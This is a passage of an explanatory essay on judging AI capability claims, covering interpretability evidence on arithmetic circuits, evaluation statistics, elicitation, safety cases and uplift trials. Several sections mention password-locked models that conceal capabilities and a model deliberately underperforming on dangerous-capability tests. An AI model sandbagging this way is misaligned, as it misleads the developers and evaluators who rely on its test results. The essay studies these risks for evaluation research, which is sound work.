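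Tests on new cases can rule out some of the processes a model might be using. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its moves were legal 99.99% of the time. They then trained it again without a quarter of the possible lines of play. In games that included those lines, 99.98% of its moves were legal. The model can't have looked up positions it had never seen. Yetman considers this strong evidence against a look-up table, but not proof of any particular alternative, because any process that would pass the test remains possible.

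### Human-level results and human-like processes

A dispute about a model called Centaur shows how easily people infer mechanism from performance. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its creators regard it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) argues that such claims rest on an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of concluding from human-level performance that a system works the way people do.

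Da Pelo and colleagues tested five other language models on one of Centaur's tasks, in which a person makes two choices in a row and may then receive a reward. These models weren't fine-tuned on the human data and were given only retrieved information about how the task's rewards worked. They matched 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison is rough, because the other models' probabilities were estimated from 150 repeated answers, while Centaur's figures came directly from its token probabilities. Still, it is reasonable evidence that a model can fit human choices well without whatever fine-tuning added to Centaur.

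Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur's inner workings against theories of how people do this task. The theories require learning from each reward as it arrives, planning with a model of where each first choice leads, and a working memory. Centaur got credit only for keeping information available between the two choices, which carried a sixth of the total weight. The ratio of functional to structural features is then

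(5/6) / (1/6 + 0.01) ≈ 4.7

where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A value above 1 means that the system departs substantially from the theories.

This is a sensible way to judge whether Centaur explains human thought, but a bad way to judge what a model can do. Centaur lost marks, for example, because it can hold more items in memory than the three or four that people can. The paper compares AI systems to aeroplanes, which fly, but not the way birds do. A mechanistic account of capability therefore requires a model to have a process that performs the task, but not necessarily the process a person would use.

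### Reading information from activations

While a network runs, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its activations and weights. Their weakest evidence comes from reading information in the activations, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input or the answer.

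In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used probes to find out where language models produce the answers to arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the prompt to predict the answer from 1,000 possibilities. In Llama3-8B, the probes were accurate only at the last position, the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward.

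Yetman measures what an internal state R tells us about a feature z by mutual information,

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. The last digit of a random two-digit sum has ten equally likely values, so H is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If an activation shows only whether the sum is odd or even, five values remain, H(z | R) is 2.32 bits, and the activation carries 1 bit about the last digit.

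A successful probe doesn't show that the network computed the answer. If the activations encode two numbers a and b accurately enough, even a linear probe can add them. It can do this by giving each candidate answer k the score k(a + b) − k²/2, which is highest at k = a + b. For 23 + 34, the candidate 57 scores 1,624.5, while 56 and 58 both score 1,624. Because the margin is so small, the activations would have to encode a and b very precisely, though a more complex probe might need less precision.

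A probe may also have learned the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, with 72% to 97% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Failed probes are also hard to interpret, because a different probe might have succeeded. Yetman recommends trying many kinds of simple probe before concluding that the information isn't there.

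### Changing activations and tracing circuits

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. One common method is activation patching. For example, researchers run the model on 23 + 34 and save its activations at the first number. They then run it on 41 + 34 and replace the activations at the first number with the saved ones. If the answer moves from 75 toward 57, those activations carried the first number into the calculation.

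Nanda and colleagues combined both methods on Othello-GPT. With a probe, they could determine from the activations whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held an opponent's. They then altered the activations to switch the owner of one piece, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yetman takes this as good evidence that the model represents the board. Yetman says a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Probes help to establish the first two conditions, and interventions help to establish the last two.

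Even then, the model doesn't always use its representation of the board. Late in a game, it often computed its next move before it had computed the board state, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. A researcher using only a probe would have found the board state in the activations and might have assumed that it explained those moves.

Interventions have weaknesses too. A network often has more than one route to an answer, so removing a part that normally contributes may change nothing. One set of activations can also carry several kinds of information. If deleting the part that holds the first number also destroys the model's record of which operation to perform, researchers can't tell from the model's wrong answers which loss caused them. They can partly check for this by testing whether probes for the other information still work after the change.

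The most detailed evidence is a description of a circuit, meaning a small set of components that together perform the task. Nikankin and colleagues found that in the arithmetic circuit, a few attention heads (components that copy information between positions) bring the numbers and the operator to the last position. Blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then produce the answer there. To check the circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many arithmetic prompts, and computed its faithfulness:

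F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none)

N is the score the model gives to the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone, the model with every component averaged out, and the full model. If the three values of N were 0.97, 0.25 and 1, F would be 0.72/0.75 = 0.96, the average that Nikankin and colleagues found across the four basic operations. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of sums right, because N can be close to 1 even when the right answer scores just below a wrong one.

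### How networks add

Interpretability researchers have studied addition more closely than almost any other skill, and they don't agree on how language models do it. The story starts with the small modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose general method later became known as the Clock algorithm. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 9 and 5 come to 14, which is 2. In terms of angles x and y, the network could do this with

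cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Zhong and colleagues found in "The Clock and the Pizza" that some small transformers do the same task with a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm. Yip and colleagues later reported that one of its steps computes the cosine of the combined angle from the cosine of half that angle, using something like numerical integration. Ideal versions of both algorithms get every sum right, so only evidence from inside the network could distinguish them.

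Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that ordinary language models use a form of the Clock. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In all three, the activations for a number formed what they call a generalised helix, which amounts to a straight line plus circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. The table shows where 23, 34 and their sum would lie.

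| | 23 | 34 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle of 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 (7 wraps around) |
| Circle of 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Circle of 100 | 23 | 34 | 57 |
| Line | 23 | 34 | 57 |

The line alone would be enough if the network could read positions on it exactly, but 57 and 58 are very close together on it. They are also close on the circle of 100, at 3.6 degrees apart, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles to improve accuracy, much as people add with decimal digits rather than slide rules.

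To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched in their fitted helix instead of the real activations for the first number. The fit uses only nine functions of the number, but at its best layer it had 86% of the effect of patching in the real activations. A standard statistical summary of the same size had 73% of the effect, and a polynomial curve had 37%. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

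Kantamneni and Tegmark found the two input numbers and their sum inside the network, but they couldn't isolate the step in between, where the MLPs combine the numbers. They suspect that the MLPs use the formula for cos(x + y), which is plausible but unproven. Their model of individual neurons reproduced only about 75% of the performance that the real neuron values gave.

Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that there was no algorithm. Of the neurons that mattered most for each operation, 91% responded to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder. The answer comes from the combined effect of many such neurons.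 If some neurons boost answers from 50 to 59, others boost odd answers, and others boost answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, only 57 is boosted by all three groups. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

The researchers tested the role of these heuristics by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally lowered accuracy less on other sums. Removing neurons chosen for a particular sum had a much larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics hadn't replaced an earlier method.

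The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The conditions that single out 57 in the example are its positions on the circle of 2 and the circle of 5 and its rough position on the line. A researcher may see a set of separate rules when looking at one neuron at a time, and a helix when looking at all the activations together. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the activations of the important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. But this isn't conclusive, since a network could represent numbers on a helix and still combine them through many separate rules. They also accept that the Clock could be one of several methods. The helix did worse than the standard statistical summary on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

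### Which of these is adding

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm such as the column addition that children learn, but this contrast doesn't show that the models can't really add. Children who add in columns also rely on memorized sums of single digits. Nor does using an algorithm guarantee success. GPT-J gets about a fifth of its sums wrong even if Kantamneni and Tegmark are right that it uses the Clock, while Llama3-8B could be using heuristics and still be more reliable. Any sensible version of the mechanistic account requires the process to work often enough, so it needs a threshold, as the performance account does.

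Whoever claims that a model can add has to decide which processes count as "adding", because the activations don't determine this. They do so mainly by specifying which sums the claim covers. A stored table is enough for two-digit sums but not for addition in general. Yetman makes a similar point about heuristics. Maha's habit of turning right works from many starting points in one city but would fail in another, so whether it counts as robust depends on where she needs to drive.

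Knowing how a model does arithmetic helps to predict where it will start to fail. The main straight-line pattern in GPT-J's number activations breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A good score on two-digit sums may therefore not carry over to sums with longer numbers. The form of the question may also matter. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle arithmetic in symbols, words and code. If they don't, a circuit found for "23 + 34" is weak evidence of how the model handles "twenty-three plus thirty-four".

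### When the inside and the outside disagree

On the mechanistic account, a model can get a sum wrong and still be able to add. The small modular-addition network had a method for adding but got sums wrong while memorised answers interfered with it. Similarly, until someone supplies the password, password-locked models fail at tasks they are able to do.

Ordinary errors can be similar. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, they found more relevant heuristic neurons for the wrong answers, not fewer as they had expected, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less strongly. So the model seems to have used the same mechanism on the sums it failed, with slightly too weak an effect. This looks more like a slip than an inability to add, though an average over 50 prompts can't explain any one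 mistake.

Suppose that a model answers 67 to 23 + 34, but a probe finds 57 in its activations. The model may have known the answer without giving it, but the probe could also have done the addition itself, or 57 could be present without affecting the output. Better evidence that the model knew the answer would be that strengthening the activations that carry 57 makes it say 57, and that the same kind of intervention works for other sums. On the performance account, the model fails this sum either way. That failure matters for deciding whether to rely on the model's answers, while the 57 matters for deciding whether a small change could make the model much better.

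### Moving a capability from one model to another

Balasubramanian and colleagues made such a change on a larger scale, using the activations of one model to improve another. They started with two versions of a source model, one without the desired skill and one with it, such as Qwen3-4B before and after post-training. They ran the same unlabelled questions through both versions and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer, which gave one direction per layer.

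The target model may have longer lists of activations, so they fit a linear map between the main patterns in the two models' activations and use it to translate the directions. While the target model answers a question, they change its activations h at each layer to

h/|h| + α v/|v|

and rescale the result to the original length of h. Here v is the translated direction, the bars stand for length, and α sets the strength of the change. No weights change. The table gives the results for two target models, with the post-trained version of each for comparison.

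| Target model and test | Unchanged | With the added direction | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, MATH | 8.0% | 20.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, AGIEval Math | 61.1% | 71.3% | 67.8% |

In the first row, the source was a larger model and the skill was step-by-step reasoning. In the second, the source was the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which is very unlikely to have passed on mathematical knowledge that the target lacked. The added direction is the same for every question, so it can't contain the solutions. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies what a model learned in pre-training, and they found larger gains where the skill was already stronger. However, they chose α and other settings by searching for what worked best on separate development questions, so the method needs some tuning for each case.

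Balasubramanian and colleagues propose the "Master Key Hypothesis", that capabilities exist as directions in a model's activations. Their results support a weaker claim, that a direction can get a model to reason in steps. The direction may only start a process that the rest of the network carries out. On the mechanistic account, the capability would then be whatever does the mathematics after the direction activates it. This distinction is easy to miss because the paper uses "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably.

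The higher score also may not belong to the original model. Harding and Sharadin define a model partly by its parameters, and adding a fixed vector at each layer is very much like changing some of them. By their standard, the 71.3% score belongs to a slightly different model and is indirect evidence about the original. It is still quite strong evidence, because the change is so simple.

### Many explanations for one network

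A more basic objection is that looking inside may not settle which process a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is also the last digit when adding two binary digits. There are several ways to build it from simpler steps, such as

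- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first listed every circuit within it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the steps of each one. In a perfect match, changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

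Larger networks had many more circuit interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over, although they think anyone who believes it disappears in larger networks should show why. One of their results gives some hope, because networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, and language models do many things with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several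 kinds of test, or accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network.

The roughly 45,500 interpretations differ only in how the network computes XOR, so the result undermines claims that the network uses a particular algorithm much more than claims that it can compute XOR. With language models, two explanations of how a model does arithmetic may fit every sum a researcher has tried but imply different results for longer sums. The researcher can then test the model on longer sums, which means relying on behavioural evidence again.

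Some critics will say that the mechanistic account itself depends on behaviour, because a circuit counts as an addition circuit only if it produces sums. Both studies of addition in language models searched for the circuit using only sums that the model got right, and judged its parts by their effect on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose which types of heuristic to look for, so they found rules that people can recognise. Even the theories used to judge Centaur rest partly on experiments about how people choose.

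The objection is correct but less serious than it seems. An engineer can learn which chip does the adding by watching calculators that work, and then recognise the same chip in a calculator with a broken screen. Similarly, researchers can use a model's successes to identify a circuit and learn what it does, then look for evidence of it in the activations when the model refuses or makes a mistake. They can't identify a circuit this way for a task at which no model has ever succeeded.

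### What the methods can do on larger models

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and that models already show reasoning that researchers can't yet trace.

By mid-2024, researchers could apply sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. These are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few recognisable features at a time. Templeton and colleagues used them on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and one of the many features they found was for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even described itself as the bridge. Researchers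 can therefore find and alter individual concepts in a large commercial model, but this falls far short of describing the whole process behind a complex task.

The accounts of addition are more complete, but they cover a narrow case, in which the models had to give the answer as a single token. Some models split numbers into separate digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that these models must use further steps to combine the digits. The helix also explained less of what happened in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLPs have a different design. Even in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, patching every neuron would have taken too much compute, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect with a faster approximation.

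Researchers who study addition also know several ways to add, so they have a rough idea of what to look for. Someone trying to identify the process a model uses to find a security flaw in a large program would have much less idea. If they found nothing, they couldn't easily tell whether the model lacked such a process or used one they hadn't thought of.

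## What an evaluation can conclude under each account

A tester whose model fails every question can't be sure that the model lacks the capability, just as a researcher who finds no sign of a process inside a network can't be sure that the process is missing. How much either can conclude depends on what "M can do X" means. The table shows what a pass and a fail support under each account, and what else must be true for those conclusions to hold.

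| Account | A pass supports | Provided that | A fail supports | Provided that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | M does X reliably under the tested conditions | the questions are a fair sample and the grader is accurate | M doesn't do X reliably under those conditions | the questions are a fair sample and the grader is accurate |
| Latent-trait | M's level is high enough for X and for other tasks of similar difficulty | the scale orders tasks correctly for M, and memorised answers didn't raise the score | M's level is too low for X | the scale orders tasks correctly for M, and refusals or formatting didn't lower the score |
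| Conditional | M can do X | M was trying to do X | M can't do X | M was trying, and no other available conditions would have led to success |
| Mechanistic | M contains a process that computes X | the answers didn't come from a shortcut, the prompt or a tool | M contains no such process | nothing kept the process from affecting the answers |

Suppose a model gets all of 60 two-digit sums wrong. On the performance account, the tester can conclude that it can't add under those conditions. On the latent-trait account, its underlying ability is probably low, unless it refused the questions. On the conditional account, the tester has to find out whether the wrong answers were attempts, and whether a better prompt would have helped. On the mechanistic account, the result shows very little, since the network may have a working method for addition that something else overrides.

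If the model gets all 60 right, the tester can check most of the assumptions in the table by changing the numbers, editing the prompt or taking away the calculator. The assumptions behind a fail are harder to check because many concern things the tester hasn't tried.

### Why failures are the harder case

The difficulty isn't statistical. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails 60 independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

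(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A model with no successes in 60 trials could therefore have a success rate of up to about 4.9%. By the same reasoning, a model with 60 successes in 60 trials has a success rate of at least 95.1%. The two results are equally informative about the success rate under the tested conditions.

If a model fails all 60 trials of a task, its success rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 attempts and check the results would succeed at least once 99% of the time. To show with the same confidence that this attacker's chance is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 5,840 trials without a success. Meeting that 5% threshold takes about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker can make.

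The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten attempts at each of six sums don't count as 60 independent trials of addition, because a model that fails a sum once will probably fail it again. With 60 different tasks, the limit applies to the average success rate over all tasks of that kind, and the model may still always complete a few of them. A model that always succeeds on 4% of tasks and never on the others has about a 9% chance of failing all 60, yet an attacker who can choose the target needs only one task from that 4%.

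On the conditional account, only attempts count. If the model refused 50 of the 60 questions and failed the other ten, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate when trying is 26%, rather than the 4.9% obtained by counting refusals as failed attempts.

All these limits apply only to the tested conditions. Sixty failures with one prompt don't establish how the model would perform with another prompt, with a scaffold that has better tools, or after fine-tuning. The asymmetry arises because, where success under any conditions counts, the evaluator has to rule out every set of conditions to support an inability claim. The strict performance account removes the asymmetry by fixing the conditions in advance, but it also removes most of the reassurance, because an attacker can use other conditions.

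### Lower and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. For example, an evaluation can show that a model is able to find a certain kind of security flaw, but a model that fails to find one might still do so with more training, a better scaffold or a new way of using it.

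Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, it at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. When a later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. On the performance account, both the 5% and the 71% were correct for their conditions. But reading the 5% as a limit on what people could do with GPT-4 Turbo would have been badly wrong.

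Barnett and Thiergart add that testing the parts of a dangerous task separately doesn't solve the problem, because a model that narrowly fails every part might still learn what it lacks from information in its prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart's claim about lower bounds, that success on a task conclusively establishes the capability, is true on the performance account but not on the others. A model that outputs 57 because the prompt told it to hasn't shown that it can add. This matters less for dangerous tasks, since a working exploit does the same damage whether the model reasoned its way to it or remembered it. But the difference does matter when predicting whether the model can exploit new software. Barnett and Thiergart also warn against carrying a score from one setting to another. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well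 on more questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set.

They are right that no number of failures proves a capability absent. They go further and say that failures don't provide strong evidence of absence, and this depends on how good the testers are at finding capabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and the testers' methods would reveal it 90% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability that the model has it falls to

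(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

With methods that work only half the time, it falls to 33%. The first result could reasonably change a decision, while the second probably shouldn't change it much.

Barnett and Thiergart could reply that nobody knows the 90%, because testers have no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance. Estimates from password-locked models are probably optimistic, since the hidden capabilities in these models may be unusually easy to restore. Testers also can't fine-tune a model on examples of something no person knows how to do, so their methods are likely to work worst for capabilities beyond human ability.

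### Whether the model has to cooperate

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, uses a different, theoretical argument to reach a similar conclusion. It takes as an axiom that an agent's behaviour depends on its input only through what the agent perceives, so the agent must respond in the same way to any two inputs that look the same to it. Mahran describes an agent by its partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart.

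Suppose a model misreads every 8 as a 3. It can't distinguish 28 + 34 from 23 + 34, so it gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. A model that answers both correctly can therefore tell the sums apart. But identical answers don't show that a model can't, because a model that reads the digits correctly can still give the same answer to both.

Mahran proves a general version of this. If one agent draws every distinction that another draws, it could respond in a way that exactly matches the other's behaviour. No behavioural test, however long, could then tell the two apart. A safety argument that rests only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model cooperates by using the distinctions it can draw.

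An evaluation's conclusions also depend on what the evaluator can perceive. In one of Mahran's examples, a judge sees worked solutions but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. Each solution's reasoning is either valid or flawed, so the judge sorts 20 kinds of solution into ten groups. One model reads the reasoning and another doesn't, but both reply with a valid solution that has the same final answer, so the judge can't tell them apart. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning would let a cooperative model show that it reads the reasoning too, but a model that failed the new test might still be able to do so.

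The proof is short because the theory allows an agent to respond in any way to what it perceives. Mahran leaves open whether a real model could work out the required responses. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect match is possible, but it gives no probability that could replace the 9% in the example above.

The result also concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, so on this theory it has the finest possible partition even if it can't add. Mahran acknowledges this. The guarantee of catching a weak model therefore rarely applies to language models, whose wrong answers mostly come from what they do with a question rather than from failing to distinguish it from others. Random sampling weakens the guarantee further, because a model that can't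 tell two inputs apart could still answer both correctly by luck, with a probability of up to one in four.

Still, the argument is useful for showing what a claim of inability assumes. Mahran's requirement that the model cooperate plays much the same role as the condition about trying in Harding and Sharadin's account. Ordinary refusals already violate this requirement, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, which could lead its developer to adopt inadequate security. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model and so may reveal what no question put to the original would. Looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem, because a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states can't show that the model fails to distinguish them.

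### What developers and regulators do instead

Developers have no proof of what a model can't do when they decide whether to train, release and protect it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, argued that tests of dangerous capabilities should inform these decisions, along with tests of a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm.

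Developers can use such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. In an inability argument, the developer identifies a harmful task, tests the model on safer substitutes, and argues from its failures that it couldn't help with the harmful task. According to Barnett and Thiergart, safety cases often rest on two premises. The first is that a model which doesn't show a capability under testing probably can't cause harm with it. This premise assumes the conditional account, or the version of the performance account on which success under any conditions counts, because an attacker won't be limited to the tester's prompts. The premise is reasonable only if the evaluators are better than likely attackers at getting the model to perform.

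Evaluators can have advantages over attackers. They may be able to test a version of the model without safety training, or fine-tune it for the dangerous task. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that these advantages last only while the weights are secure. If someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers can do the same things. The risk from a model acting on its own is even harder to bound, because the model might use capabilities that no person has managed to elicit.

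The second premise is that weaker capabilities, called precursor capabilities, will appear as warning signs before the dangerous capability. This assumes something like the latent-trait account, on which a model's level rises through easier tasks before it reaches harder ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the premise could fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be so small that a model crosses it between tests, or a single improvement may produce both at once. A better elicitation method could be such an improvement, even without new training. The premise is more reliable when the dangerous task requires the precursor than when the two have only tended to appear in that order.

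OpenAI took a more direct approach before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its threshold for High capability in both areas.

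This approach is close to the conditional account, but the claim it supports also covers fine-tuned versions of the model. For a decision about releasing weights, it doesn't much matter whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it, because an attacker benefits either way. The conclusion depends on OpenAI's fine-tuning being at least as good as any that an attacker will try. That is a demanding assumption, because released weights can't be recalled and attackers can use methods invented after the release.

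A developer that can't make an inability argument can say so. Reuters reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and in September it classified the model as Critical. The August statement left open whether Astra had the capability. It treated what a model "can" do as including what it would do under conditions OpenAI hadn't tested, as the conditional account does. On the performance account, OpenAI could simply have reported which tests Astra had passed and failed.

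Under precautionary classification, a developer handles this uncertainty by treating a model as having a capability until the developer can show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had ruled out the need for them in earlier models but could no longer do so, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed them. If the expected harm from a model that has a capability is 50 times the cost of safeguards that would prevent it, the safeguards are worth adopting whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 2%. A 9% chance remaining after a fairly good search would be more than enough to justify them.

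The rule works on any account of capability because it requires only a probability that the model has the capability, not a definite answer. Its weakness is that it burdens models that turn out to be harmless. It also gives the developer a reason to define the capability narrowly, so that fewer models are suspected of having it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as better scaffolds, more computation and fine-tuning, to reduce the risk of underestimating a model. The elicitation should at least match what relevant misuse actors could manage, and should also match the conditions in which developers expect people to use the model. Matching misuse actors follows the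 conditional account but limits the search to what those actors could do, while matching expected use follows the performance account. The limit makes the search achievable, since evaluators don't have to try every possible prompt. But part of the uncertainty then lies in estimating what attackers can do, which is especially hard when the attackers are governments, whose abilities are mostly secret.

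### What people can do with a model

Misuse involves a person as well as a model, so even a correct conclusion about the model's capabilities may not be enough to determine how dangerous it is. Carro and colleagues distinguish capability evaluations from impact evaluations. Impact evaluations usually study human subjects and treat the AI system's help as an intervention, as a medical trial treats a drug.

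*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, without an instructor or protocols, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and let the other 77 also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

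Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but access to them didn't raise the rate at which people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

A model's good answers on a test are therefore weak evidence that a novice can do the work with its help. Some of the gap came from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Users also had to know what to ask, and manual skills are hard to learn from text, which probably both added to the gap. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

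The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped, for the same reason that 60 failures don't rule out that a model can add. Only nine people in total completed the core tasks. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the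 main result.

The four successes with models support the claim that "novices can do this with M", but slightly more novices succeeded without models, so that claim is the wrong one to test on its own. A release decision depends on the difference the model makes, often called uplift, and measuring it requires a comparison group. Uplift may also depend on the user. An expert who could spot the wrong sequences might gain more from the same models, or might gain less because they already knew the procedures. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't support an inability claim about the much stronger models released since.

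### What a report has to state

Many published results omit the conditions a reader needs to judge a capability claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that this is becoming more common.

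The models tested were often well behind the best available. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points below the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is 17 points. The 10.45-point estimate is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. For 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

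The figures on missing information are more direct, although they too depend on a language model that extracted the details. Among papers with readable full text:

- 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation.
- 21.2% of those testing a model with a reasoning mode said whether it was on.
- 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools said whether it had them.
- 1.2% of those the audit could assess reported every setting that applied to their model.

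As Gringras and Salahshoor stress, an old model or a missing setting doesn't make a paper's result wrong, but it limits what follows from it. It again weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones. If one model reliably diagnoses a disease, some AI system can do it, and newer systems probably can as well. But one model's failure doesn't show that "AI" can't do it, especially when stronger models were available or the tester had left reasoning switched off. This difference exists even when the models are equally out of date, and the audit found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than papers with positive ones.

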